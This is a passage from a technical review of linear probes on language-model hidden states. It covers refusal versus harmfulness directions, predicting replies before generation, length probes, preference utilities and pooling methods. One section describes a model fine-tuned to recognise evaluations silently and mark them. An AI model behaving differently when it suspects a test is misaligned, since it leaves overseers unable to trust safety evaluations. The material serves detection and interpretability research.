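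A detector built from a few kinds of harm should then struggle with others, and Latent Guard did. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe messages was 54% to 58%, depending on the model, compared with 70% for Llama Guard 3. The Llama 2 version caught 73% of unsafe messages but also flagged 65% of safe ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught only 20% to 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of harmful examples from the dataset, such as 50, to its centre raised this to 83% to 95%. These last figures cover only harmful categories, so they do not show whether the added examples caused more false alarms. Many of the texts were also not clear instructions, and the end of an angry comment may be a different kind of position from the end of a request.

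### Accepted does not mean judged harmless

Zhao and colleagues argue that when a model accepts a harmful request, its state at the prompt-final token may resemble those of harmless requests only because the model is about to accept them all. Earlier studies often assumed that states at this token cluster by harmfulness. Under that assumption, the similarity would suggest that the model had mistaken the harmful request for a harmless one. The same caution applies to the question about strangling options, whose state resembles that of a dangerous request at the prompt-final token but that of a harmless request at the instruction-final token.

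They also cite a finding from earlier work that fits this account. A direction computed at the prompt-final token from refused harmful and refused harmless requests did not always induce refusal effectively. If the usual direction at that token mainly represented harmfulness, this one should still have worked, because the two groups still differed in harmfulness. The usual direction's effect seems to depend on a difference in refusal, which this comparison removed.

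For a harmfulness detector, the choice of token position matters most on requests the model wrongly accepts or refuses. A probe at the prompt-final token may perform very well on ordinary data, where harm and refusal coincide. If it has learned to detect refusal, it will flag harmful requests the model would refuse anyway and miss the ones the model would accept. This problem shows up only if the test data includes such requests.

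### A test on a reasoning model

Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and warn that it might not extend to larger models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested it on GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it replies. The harm direction came from the instruction-final token and from pairs of similarly worded requests, for instance one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about managing them honestly. To measure how well the direction separated harmful from harmless requests, Reblitz-Richardson used d-prime:

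d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation

The two groups' mean scores were 5.01 standard deviations apart. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC would be above 0.999. The cosine between the harm direction and the refusal direction from later in the prompt was 0.16, close to the value in Llama 2.

The two readings are therefore separable in GPT-OSS, but only when taken at different tokens. When both directions came from the instruction-final token, their cosine was 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson points out that the directions were built from overlapping sets of requests, so at that token they were almost the same by construction. The cosine of 0.16 across different tokens could reflect the change of token as much as a change of concept, as with the truth directions before and after "Answer". Ruling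 this out would require testing GPT-OSS with mismatched groups.

Repeating the steering experiment gave mixed results. Adding the harm direction changed 33% of the judgments of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In Llama 3.1 it changed 23% in the first test but none in a stricter one that matched the strength of the steering and included a random direction for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen model alone. The evidence from GPT-OSS consists of projections and cosines, so it shows that harmfulness can be decoded at the instruction-final token but not that the model uses it there.

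Reblitz-Richardson used patching in three other models to test how much the harm direction contributes to refusal. The experiment replaced the information reaching a template token just before the reply with information from a matched request, then measured the change along the refusal direction. Restricting the patch to the harm direction preserved 33% of the full effect in OLMo-3, 38% in Qwen2.5 and 59% in Llama 3.1. Harmfulness appears to contribute to refusal, as the correlation in Llama 2 also suggested, but much of what drives refusal lies outside this direction. The experiment used small sets of request pairs and measured a projection rather than the models' actual replies.

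The template token has another property that affects probing. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the states there really occupy, using the participation ratio:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

The λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. If ten components had equal variance and the rest had none, the ratio would be 10. At the template token it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in the four models, although the states have thousands of entries. Tokens in the text itself had higher ratios at the same layers, above 33 in each of the three models without a reasoning trace. The lower ratio at the template token makes sense if the states there differ mainly in what the model is about to do.

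With so few dimensions, it is hard to show that a concept is missing. Reblitz-Richardson tried to measure how much of a direction at the template token of OLMo-3 lay within a small subspace representing moral content. Even directions known to concern morality had only 0.40 to 0.47 of their length in that subspace, less than the 0.56 that random directions with a realistic spread could reach by chance. A low value at this token therefore does not show whether the model represents moral content. A researcher who used this method to show that the template tokens contain no information about harmfulness would face the same problem.

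For a reasoning model, the end of the prompt may also be too early to find a settled refusal. When Reblitz-Richardson started GPT-OSS's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, the model refused all seven requests tested. The sample is small, but it shows that text after the prompt's last token can change the decision, so a probe at that token can at most read the refusal the model is heading towards.

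Unlike the template tokens, the instruction-final token changes from one request to the next, so a probe there may partly detect the word that ends the request instead of the harm in it. To rule this out, a researcher can compare harmful and harmless requests that end in the same word.

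## Predicting a response from the last token of the prompt

The state at the last prompt token cannot depend on the reply, but it affects the reply because the model predicts the first token from it and every later token can attend to it. Training therefore shapes this state to help predict later tokens as well as the first, and a model may learn to compute something there that it needs only many words later. The prompt also contains much of what determines the reply, such as the topic and any instructions about format. A probe that predicts the reply from this state may be using information about the first token, preparation for later text, or features of the prompt that tend to go with certain replies.

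Predicting the response from the last prompt token takes a single pass over the prompt. If the prediction is reliable, a system can act on it before the model generates any text.

### An early warning before the first word

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B write an explanation before answering questions such as whether osteoclasts, a type of bone cell, deposit or resorb bone. The prompt ended with "Explanation:", and a linear probe read the hidden state at that colon in layer 18 of 32. The probe had to predict which option the model would choose after its explanation, whether or not that option was right. Ashok and May call the probe's accuracy at this task its consistency.

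Consistency was above chance on all eight multiple-choice datasets but varied widely, so the probe could not simply replace the model. The researchers therefore let it predict only when it was confident, using ideas from conformal prediction, a method that sets a confidence threshold from held-out examples. In its standard form, each possible behaviour y for a prompt x gets a score

S(x, y) = 1 − (probability the probe gives to y)

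Suppose there are n validation prompts and the acceptable error rate is ε. The method computes the score of the true behaviour for each prompt, sorts these scores from low to high, and uses the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new prompt, it returns every behaviour that scores at or below the threshold. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the validation prompts, the score of its true behaviour is equally likely to fall at any rank among the validation scores, so the returned set contains the true behaviour with probability at least 1 − ε.

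This guarantee covers all prompts together, and the returned set may hold several behaviours or none. An early warning needs a single prediction and a low error rate among the warnings it gives. In their experiments, Ashok and May used a more direct rule, choosing the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the probe's confident predictions on the validation set were right. For example, if 300 validation prompts pass a threshold and the probe is right on 273 of them, its accuracy is 91% and the threshold qualifies. When its confidence is below the chosen threshold, the probe defers to the model.

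The paper's conformal guarantee does not apply to this rule. Choosing the lowest threshold that passes on one validation set favours thresholds that passed by luck, so accuracy on new prompts can fall below 90%. In one test it fell to 84%.

| Behaviour to predict | Approximate share of prompts with a confident prediction | Consistency on those prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Declining an unanswerable question (KnownUnknown) | 15% | Over 90% |
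| Declining an unanswerable question (SelfAware) | 44% | Over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request (WildJailbreak) | 83% | Over 90% |
| Failing to produce the required JSON format | At least 8% on two datasets, none on a third | At least 84% |

The probes could also predict whether the model would give a low-confidence answer, but were typically confident on only about 4% of prompts.

Ashok and May then used the probe to skip explanations on 27 classification datasets, including sentiment, topic and fact-checking tasks. This cut forward passes by 65% on average. Accuracy fell by at most 1.34 points and rose slightly on average, because when the probe mispredicted the model's answer, that answer would often have been wrong anyway. When they trained and calibrated the probe on other datasets for the same task, the saving rose to 81% but accuracy fell by 2.3 points on average. The conformal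 guarantee doesn't apply in that setting, because it depends on the validation and test prompts coming from the same source.

The saving is measured against a model that always writes its explanation. A model that answers directly would save these tokens too, so the result doesn't show that a probe is the best way to save them. It also doesn't show that the model had already computed its answer at the colon. On a sentiment dataset, for instance, the probe could classify the review from the same features that the model would later use.

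The researchers also probed different positions along the prompt. On CosmoQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about short passages, consistency was close to random in the first quarter of the question, rose slowly, and jumped at the last few tokens. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since a state before the answer options cannot reflect them.

Ashok and May's probes did little better than chance at predicting whether the model would choose a wrong option. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot detect an error if doing so needs knowledge the model lacks. That can't be a general rule for this position, because Orgad and colleagues reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82 at the end of the question on trivia, arithmetic and pronouns.

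### How well any such probe can do

All replies sampled from one prompt share the same state at the prompt's last token, so a probe on that state can at best rank prompts by their chance of a correct reply. How well this ranking separates correct replies from wrong ones depends on how much that chance varies between prompts.

Suppose half the prompts succeed 90% of the time and the other half 30%. Among 100 replies, 50 from each half, there will on average be 60 correct replies, 45 from the easy prompts and 15 from the hard ones. The 40 wrong replies consist of 5 from easy prompts and 35 from hard ones. A perfect probe gives every easy prompt a higher score than every hard one. Of the 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and a wrong reply, it ranks 45 × 35 = 1,575 in the right order. It ranks 15 × 5 = 75 in the wrong order, because the correct reply came from a hard prompt and the wrong one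 from an easy prompt. The other 750 pairs are ties, which count half:

AUROC = (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 ≈ 0.81

No probe that reads only the prompt can do better on these data, however large or well trained it is.

The general formula follows from comparing two randomly chosen prompts with success probabilities p and p′. The first succeeds and the second fails with probability p(1 − p′), and the reverse happens with probability p′(1 − p). By ranking the prompt with the higher success rate first, the best probe gets the more likely of these two outcomes right:

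maximum AUROC = E[larger of p(1 − p′) and p′(1 − p)] / E[p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)]

Here E is the average over pairs of prompts. The two probabilities differ by p − p′, so the larger one is half their sum plus half of |p − p′|. If μ is the overall success rate, their sum averages 2μ(1 − μ), which gives

maximum AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4μ(1 − μ))

In the example, two random prompts come from different halves half the time, and their success rates then differ by 0.6, so E|p − p′| is 0.3. With μ = 0.6, the formula again gives 0.81. If every prompt succeeds 60% of the time, the maximum is 0.5. If every prompt either always succeeds or always fails, as happens when the model always chooses the most likely next token, the maximum is 1.

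A probe that reads the finished answer can exceed this ceiling because it can also separate right from wrong answers to the same prompt. To compare the two positions fairly, researchers should report how they sampled the answers and ideally estimate each prompt's success rate from repeated samples.

### Length at the end of the prompt and during the reply

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe at the last token of the prompt to predict the length of the reply in tokens. They used instruction-tuned Llama, Olmo and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In all 20 combinations of model and dataset, the probe had a lower average error than a baseline that always guessed the dataset's median length. On the five natural-language datasets, the probe's error was 57% to 88% of the baseline's.

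For Llama on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the median guess was off by 58.7 tokens on average and the probe by 42.3. The researchers then sampled ten new replies to each of the 1,319 test prompts. On average, a reply's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens and from the median of all ten by 30.0. The lowest error possible from the prompt alone lies between these two figures. Most of the probe's error therefore comes from random sampling, which can't be predicted from the prompt.

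Merzouk and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the number of remaining tokens from the state at any token of the reply. To see what the later states added, they compared this probe with a countdown that starts at the estimate made at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for each token written. The table gives the average errors for Llama, in tokens, over all positions in the replies.

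| Dataset | Median guess | Countdown from the prompt's end | Probe at every generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice with reasoning) | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
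| TriviaQA (trivia) | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |

Across the three models, the probe at every token beat the countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 cases, came within a token of it in two, and did worse in five. The probe can do worse because the countdown is given the exact number of tokens written so far, while the probe has only the hidden state. Given that disadvantage, the 13 cases where it did better are good evidence that the later states contain new information about the remaining length.

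The trivia row shows that the way of averaging matters. At the end of the prompt, the first probe beat the median guess on TriviaQA, with an error of 44.2 tokens against 57.9. When used as a countdown, it did no better than the median guess, perhaps because averaging over all positions gives long replies more weight.

A reply can change course partway through, which gives later tokens new information about its length. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the predicted remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait", while it fell by 0.7 at comparable tokens. There were only 55 such cases, and the probe may just have learned that "Wait" tends to come before a lot more text. Even so, a probe at the end of the prompt can't use that word, because the model hasn't written it yet. All of these results exclude replies that reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed more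 than 30% of Llama's replies on OpenThoughts.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the first and last generated tokens in *LARFT*, a paper on training models to write to a requested length. They gave Qwen2.5-7B 100 prompts, each with a target length, and used states from every layer to predict the actual length of its reply. Predictions from the first token began to correlate with the true length only around layer 10 of 28, while those from the last token already did so at layer 2. The two tasks are quite different, because by the last token the model has already processed the text whose length is being predicted.

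Zhang and colleagues interpret the signal at the first token as planning, and found that it was strongest in the model trained with LARFT. But the prompts state the desired length, and a probe that reads only that number will predict the actual length better in any model that follows the instruction better. LARFT models do follow it better, so the correlation between predicted and actual length could rise even if training had not changed what the model represents at that token. To rule this out, one would have to show that the probe predicts differences in length among replies to prompts with the same target.

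### A plan for the answer or an estimate of difficulty

A similar problem affects probes for correctness. A probe might predict an error because the model is preparing a wrong answer, or because the model usually gets that kind of question wrong. Some of that difficulty is visible in the question's wording, for example if it mentions an event after the model's training data ends.

As a control, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared each probe with classifiers that had no access to the hidden state. Some used only the text of the question, and the one given the most information also received the question's subject area and expected difficulty. The probe's margin over the best of these classifiers estimates what the hidden state adds. The main test set had 784 factual questions, some about well-known facts, some about obscure ones, and some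 about events after the training data ended. The models always chose the most likely token.

| Model | What the probe predicted | Margin over the best text-based classifier, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Refusal or wrong answer | +7.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal or wrong answer | +16.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Refusal or wrong answer | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct or not, all questions | +2.4 |
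| Qwen3-1.7B | Correct or not, obscure questions only | −2.5 |

In Qwen and Gemma, the prompt-final state therefore contains information about a coming refusal that these classifiers could not get from the question. For correctness in Qwen, the margins were within the variation between test splits. They also slightly overstate the probe's advantage, since Kazei compared the probe's best result across 29 layers with the best of only four classifiers. In Llama, however, the correctness probe had a margin of 21 to 25 points on two other question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. How much the state adds depends on the model and the questions.

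A large margin still doesn't show that the model has planned its response. The model may instead be estimating difficulty, for example by representing that a name is unfamiliar, which no classifier based on the wording would capture. Correctness labels cannot settle the question, because an ideal pre-generation probe would output each prompt's success rate and so give the same output for all prompts with the same rate.

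Predicting the content of the reply is a better test. A researcher can group questions by the model's success rate and check whether the probe still predicts which answer the model will give, including which wrong one. An estimate of difficulty would not help with that. But a probe might also compute the likely answer from information about the question, so the researcher has to change the model's state along the probe's direction and check whether the answer changes to match.

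Kazei pushed the prompt-final state of Qwen3-1.7B along a refusal direction, using questions the model had answered wrongly. This could make practically every reply begin like a refusal, but only about a third continued as refusals, and the rest went back to giving an answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing the state led to complete refusals at the same rate. The direction therefore seems to control how the reply begins, with no sign of a plan that lasts beyond the opening. In Gemma, a very strong push produced complete refusals 87% of the time, but weaker pushes did so only 30% to 40% of the time.

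### Evaluation awareness at eleven positions

Language models sometimes recognise that a prompt is a test and behave differently, which makes safety tests less reliable. Readers can notice this when a model mentions the test in its reasoning, but a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. To study such cases, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. They then labelled each prompt by whether the response contained the symbol.

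The researchers tested whether ten linear probes could predict the symbol before the model wrote it, using states at 11 positions. They built the probes on the original Qwen model, so none could learn what the symbol meant, and chose the best layer for each position. They describe the assistant header, the template text that opens the model's turn and ends with the prompt-final token, as the strongest position. The best probe there used a difference-in-means direction between reasoning in which the original model mentioned being tested and reasoning in which it did not. The table gives this probe's median AUROC over four datasets, with the 95th percentile for 12 neutral directions.

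| Position | Best header probe | Neutral directions, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the user's turn | 0.551 | 0.659 |
| Last token of the user's turn | 0.508 | 0.645 |
| Last token of the assistant header | 0.661 | 0.692 |
| Start of the reasoning | 0.609 | 0.662 |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 0.519 | 0.559 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.575 | 0.561 |
| Four tokens into the response | 0.520 | 0.636 |

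The peak at the header is weak evidence that this position is special. Neutral directions could score higher there, and the median score of 0.661 is not close to the score on any of the four datasets. The probe scored 0.794 on real user conversations from WildChat and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, two sets designed to study evaluation awareness, it scored 0.512 and 0.527, both within the margin of error of chance.

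BBH has a separate problem because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and this word alone predicts the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Another of the ten probes had a median of 0.687 at the first token of the user's turn, higher than the best result at the header. The state at that token cannot reflect the rest of the user's text, so the score is very unlikely to come from recognising the prompt as a test.

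Probes at later positions mostly scored near chance, with exceptions on some datasets. On BBH, for example, one probe reached 0.86 four tokens into the response. Donnelly and colleagues treat scores from positions within the response as tentative because they had to drop every response that already contained the symbol, which left fewer and less balanced examples.

The AUROC ceiling applies here too, since the model sampled its replies at random. The researchers ran 200 prompts from each of several datasets eight times and found that the overall rate of the symbol was stable. The size of the remaining variation hints at whether the same prompts produced the symbol each time, which a stable rate alone doesn't show. If every BBH prompt had produced the symbol with the average probability of 63%, the rate's standard deviation between runs would have been about 3.4 percentage points. It was 1.1,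 so most BBH prompts probably gave the same result in nearly every run. On EvalAwareBench, it was 1.9, close to the 2.3 expected if every prompt had the same probability. More of the labels there may therefore depend on sampling, although eight runs give only a rough estimate.

The low scores later in the reply are also weak evidence that the information is absent there. Donnelly and colleagues trained six of the probes on states just before sentences in the original model's reasoning, and computed the other four directions at a colon or full stop in the prompt. They applied all ten to a fine-tuned model at 11 positions, most of which were not used in training. Training a separate probe at each position, with the symbol as its label, would better estimate what a linear probe can read there.

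## Preferences read just before and just after the user's turn ends

Two 2026 studies that probed language models for preferences recommend reading on opposite sides of the marker that closes the user's turn. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* recommends the marker itself or the template tokens after it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, first read the last of those template tokens, then moved back to the last token of the user's text, where their probe was more accurate. Each position could be right for what that study measured, since Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness and refusal on different sides of the marker.

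The Gemma and Qwen models in these studies have the same sequence of template tokens between the user's text and the reply.

| Token, in order | Probe for how much the model likes a task | Probe for short-term or long-term text |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's text | Only as part of an average | Final choice |
| End-of-turn marker | Final choice for Gemma | Not compared |
| Newline | Not compared | Not compared |
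| Start-of-turn marker | Not compared | Not compared |
| Role name ("model" or "assistant") | Compared | Not compared |
| Newline before the reply | Final choice for Qwen | First choice, later dropped |

### A closing token for preference scores

Researchers were scoring texts at their final token well before these studies. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained preference models, language models that give a text a single score r for how desirable it is. An added output layer computed r from the state at the last token. For each pair of a better and a worse text, training minimised

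loss = log(1 + e^(r_worse − r_better))

Two equal scores give a loss of about 0.69, and a lead of 3 for the better text gives about 0.05.

Askell and colleagues found that appending a special end-of-context token to every text sometimes improved performance, because it marks unambiguously where the text ends. Without that token, a left-to-right model has to score "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" at "Hartford", where nothing in the input shows whether the sentence is finished.

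The preference models were trained to produce a score at the final token, so training could teach them to gather the relevant information there. A chat model's end-of-turn marker also closes a text, but the model wasn't trained to produce a score at that position. A probe leaves the chat model unchanged, so it can only use what the model already stores at the marker.

### A utility for each task

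For *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and let each model choose which one to complete. From many choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher for tasks the model tends to choose. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They then gave the model each task on its own and trained a linear probe to predict the task's utility from one hidden state.

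On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and actual utility differed by at most 0.01 across the end-of-turn marker, the role name and the final newline. An average over the task's own tokens did visibly worse. On Qwen, the role name and the final newline did slightly better than the end-of-turn marker, and the researchers did not test the average. The table gives the correlations for the final probes. For the last column, the researchers trained the probes on 13 of 14 topics and tested them on the one left out.

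| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

Much of a task's utility can be predicted from its text. Harmful requests, for example, tend to have low utility. A control probe trained on embeddings from a separate text encoder did worse than the hidden-state probes for both models, and the gap widened on new topics, so the hidden states seem to contain more than a description of the task.

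The paper also concludes that the template positions give essentially the same direction, but the cosines it reports compare probes from different layers at one position, so they don't test this directly. Similar accuracy doesn't show that two probes share a direction either. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from Gemma's states and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original. It failed on new topics, which suggests that it had learned topic-specific cues. Applying the probe from one template token to the states at another would be a better test.

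If the probe reads the model's evaluation, its score should change when the evaluation changes but the task doesn't. The researchers instructed Gemma to play an evil character and compared harmful requests with harmless ones. At the end of a reply that carried out the request, harmful cases normally scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones, but they scored 1.15 higher with the evil character. At the end of the user's turn, the gap shrank but did not reverse, so the score there may still depend partly on the harm in the request, regardless of the character's evaluation. Instructions to lie did reverse the probe's scores for true and false statements at that position.

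### Steering the tasks and patching the marker

To test whether the direction influences choices, the researchers added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from the tokens of the other, at layer 23 of Gemma. The vector's length was at most 6% of a typical hidden state's. Over that range, the probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 when they steered against it to about 0.99 when they steered towards it. A random direction had no effect.

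This is strong evidence that the direction can control the choice, but it is not evidence that the model uses the state at the end-of-turn marker, because the researchers steered the tasks' own tokens. The direction also isn't necessary for choosing, since removing it from every token left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged.

Steering barely worked on Qwen, even though its probe had a higher correlation than Gemma's. The difference in probability between steering towards a task and steering against it was 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma at the same relative strength. The Qwen test used only ten pairs of tasks, but much stronger steering did not help.

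The researchers used patching to test whether the model uses the state at the end-of-turn marker to choose between tasks. They ran Gemma on a pair of tasks, ran it again with the tasks in reverse order, and moved the marker's state from the second run into the first. They also moved the state at the following newline, which had no effect when moved alone. Patching all layers changed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. Patching one layer at a time had almost no effect up to layer 24, changed more than half of the choices in layers 28 to 34, and had almost no effect from layer 35 onwards. A probe could still read preferences from the marker after layer 35, even though the model had stopped using that information from the marker.

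It is less clear what the marker's state contains. In a follow-up on 200 prompts, the same patch changed 84% of choices, but only 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The researchers infer that the state records both which slot to choose, first or second, and which task the model prefers, and that these two cues agree when the tasks are the same. But with the order reversed, the cues conflict, because the task the model chose in one run is in the opposite slot in the other. The patch shows that the model's choice depends on the state at the marker, but not that the marker stores a preference for a particular task.

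### From the last newline to the last word

Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a much smaller model with 36 layers. Each text contained a question followed by either a short-term or a long-term answer, and their probe had to tell which kind of answer it was. For a question about what an organisation should focus on, for instance, the short-term answer was "Firefighting and troubleshooting" and the long-term answer was "Culture-building and capability development". The label depends only on the text, so it stays the same whichever answer the model would choose.

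The researchers first read the last token of the whole prompt, the newline after the role name. They then found the marker that closes the user's turn and read the token just before it, which is the last token of the answer.

| Measure | Newline before the reply | Last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy at the best layer | About 93% | 99.2% |
| Length of the difference-in-means vector | 2.62 | 30.30 |

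The correction fixed only about seven errors. The test set was a fifth of the 300 pairs of answers, or 120 texts, and accuracy rose from 93% (about 112 correct) to 99.2% (119 correct). Some of the gain may come from the identity of the answer's last word, because the probe was already about 80% accurate at layer 0.

The corrected vector steered the model. The researchers computed it at layer 26, where the probe was most accurate, but it worked best when they added it at layers 19 to 22. At the strongest setting, it raised the average log-probability per token of long-term answers by 1.22 relative to short-term ones. Their before-and-after comparison includes no steering result for the earlier vector, so it does not show how much the new position improved steering.

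### Why a longer vector need not contain more information

A probe using the earlier vector classifies 93% of new texts correctly, so the vector can't be noise. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe it as essentially noise, partly because it was so short, but the length of a difference-in-means vector only shows how far apart the two class averages are. How well a probe can separate the classes depends on d′, the distance between those averages along the probe's direction divided by the standard deviation.

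If every state at some token were ten times as large, the vector between the averages and the spread would both be ten times as large, so d′ and the probe's accuracy would stay the same. States at the newline probably vary less than states at the last word of an answer, because the newline is the same token in every prompt. A short vector there can therefore still separate the classes well.

The accuracies give a rough idea of the real change. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, and the threshold lies halfway between the averages, then

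accuracy = Φ(d′ / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 93% corresponds to a d′ of about 3.0, and 99.2% to about 4.8. By this estimate, the separation between the classes rose by about 60%, while the vector became more than 11 times as long.

The researchers could test whether a vector of length 2.62 could be noise by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the vector each time. Even two random groups of texts have slightly different averages, and the shuffled results would show how long a vector chance alone usually produces at the newline.

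The researchers scaled the vector to length 1 before using it, so its original length did not affect steering strength. If the corrected vector steers better, the reason must be its direction.

### Whether the two results conflict

The studies made different comparisons, so their results don't directly contradict each other. On Gemma, the researchers compared template tokens with an average over the whole task, which includes states from before the model had read all of it, and did not test the last token of the task alone. On Qwen3-4B, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared the last token of the text with the final newline but did not train this probe at the end-of-turn marker. The last token of the text and the end-of-turn marker might therefore have done equally well on both models.

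The difference in labels could also explain the results. Whether an answer is short-term or long-term is settled once the model has read it. How much the model likes a task matters for the reply, so the model may compute or strengthen that preference at the template tokens.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues provide some evidence for this from a separate experiment, in which the same small model chose between a smaller early payment and a larger late one. They plotted the first two principal components of the model's states at the end-of-turn marker and the next three tokens. The states before early and late choices overlapped heavily at the marker but formed clearly separate groups at the role name. In one model, then, the type of answer was easier to read before the boundary than at its end, while the model's own choice became clearer from the marker to the role name.

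This evidence is only suggestive, because a trained probe might have separated the choices at the marker too. When the prompt set a deadline, the model's choices also depended heavily on which option came first, so the groups may partly reflect that order.

Differences in model size and controls could also matter. Gemma-3-27B has nearly seven times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, and patching suggests that it already holds its choice at the end-of-turn marker. The utility probes had to predict preferences on new topics and beat a text encoder. Rios-Sialer and colleagues shuffled the labels and tested their probe on a second dataset with explicit time words, where its accuracy stayed above 95%. Those checks support a signal about time horizons in the text, but they don't test whether the model prefers one horizon.

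### Separating the text from the model's evaluation

A researcher could separate these explanations by using the same model and the same texts for both labels. Each answer, whether short-term or long-term, would come after an instruction that makes the model favour one of the two kinds of answer.

| Instruction | Answer in the text | Expected evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Favour quick results | Short-term | High |
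| Favour quick results | Long-term | Low |
| Favour lasting results | Short-term | Low |
| Favour lasting results | Long-term | High |

If each combination of instruction and answer appears equally often, neither one alone predicts the evaluation. A linear probe could predict it only if the model had combined the two. The researcher would also have to check the model's choices to confirm that the instructions changed what it prefers.

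*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* has already used a similar manipulation successfully, changing one sentence about a person's interests in a ten-sentence biography. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the matching task's score changed more than any of the other 49 tasks' scores.

The researcher would then train separate probes for the two labels at every token from the end of the answer to the newline before the reply, choosing the layer for each on validation data. All answers would need to end in the same few words so that the identity of the last token could not reveal the label. If the difference in labels explains the two recommendations, the probe for the type of answer should do best at the end of the text and the probe for the evaluation at the template tokens, in both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-4B. If a difference between the models explains them instead, both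 probes should do best on the same side of the boundary within each model, but that side should differ between the models.

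## Pooling over tokens compared with reading one token

A probe that reads one token works only if the model has moved the relevant information there. Researchers can avoid relying on this by using the hidden states of every token. Pooling combines the states into one vector and classifies that vector, while score aggregation scores each token separately and combines the scores. Papers often call both methods pooling, and for some designs they give identical results.

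### Five ways to get one score

Let h₁ to h_T be the hidden states of a text's T tokens at one layer. A probe can turn them into one score s in any of these ways:

- Last token: s = w·h_T + b
- Mean: s = w·h̄ + b, where h̄ = (h₁ + … + h_T) / T
- Maximum: s = the largest of the T values w·h_t + b
- Softmax weighting: s = Σ a_t (w·h_t) + b, where a_t is proportional to exp(w·h_t / τ)
- Attention: s = Σ a_t (v·h_t) + b, where a_t is proportional to exp(q·h_t)

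The weights a_t sum to 1 over the text. In softmax weighting, the same direction w sets both a token's weight and its score. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. With a very small τ, the pooled score is close to the maximum token score, and with a very large τ it is close to the mean.

An attention probe learns two vectors, a query q that sets each token's weight and a value vector v that sets each token's score. Suppose a text has three tokens, with q·h_t equal to 0, 0 and 2, and v·h_t equal to 1, −1 and 3. The exponentials of q·h_t are 1, 1 and 7.39, so the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. With b = 0, the probe's score is 0.11 − 0.11 + 2.36 = 2.36, whereas the unweighted average of the token scores is 1. Some attention probes have several heads, each with its own q and v, and add up their outputs.

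McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues believed they were the first to use softmax weighting in a probe on hidden states (*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, 2025). They credited the attention probe to Kantamneni and colleagues.

For a linear probe, averaging the scores is the same as scoring the average:

(1/T) Σ (w·h_t + b) = w·((1/T) Σ h_t) + b = w·h̄ + b

A researcher can therefore train a probe on averaged states and then show a score for every word. The same identity holds for an attention probe once q has determined the attention weights.

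The identity fails if anything non-linear comes before the averaging. For example, if two tokens score 4 and 0, the logistic function gives 0.88 for their mean score of 2. Applying it to each score first gives 0.98 and 0.50, which average 0.74.

The order of scoring and pooling also matters for the maximum. Some papers take the largest token score, while others build a new vector from the largest value of each entry across tokens and score that. With the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) and w = (1, −1), the token scores are 1 and −1, so the largest score is 1. The vector of largest entries is (1, 1), which scores 0.

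### How length dilutes a signal

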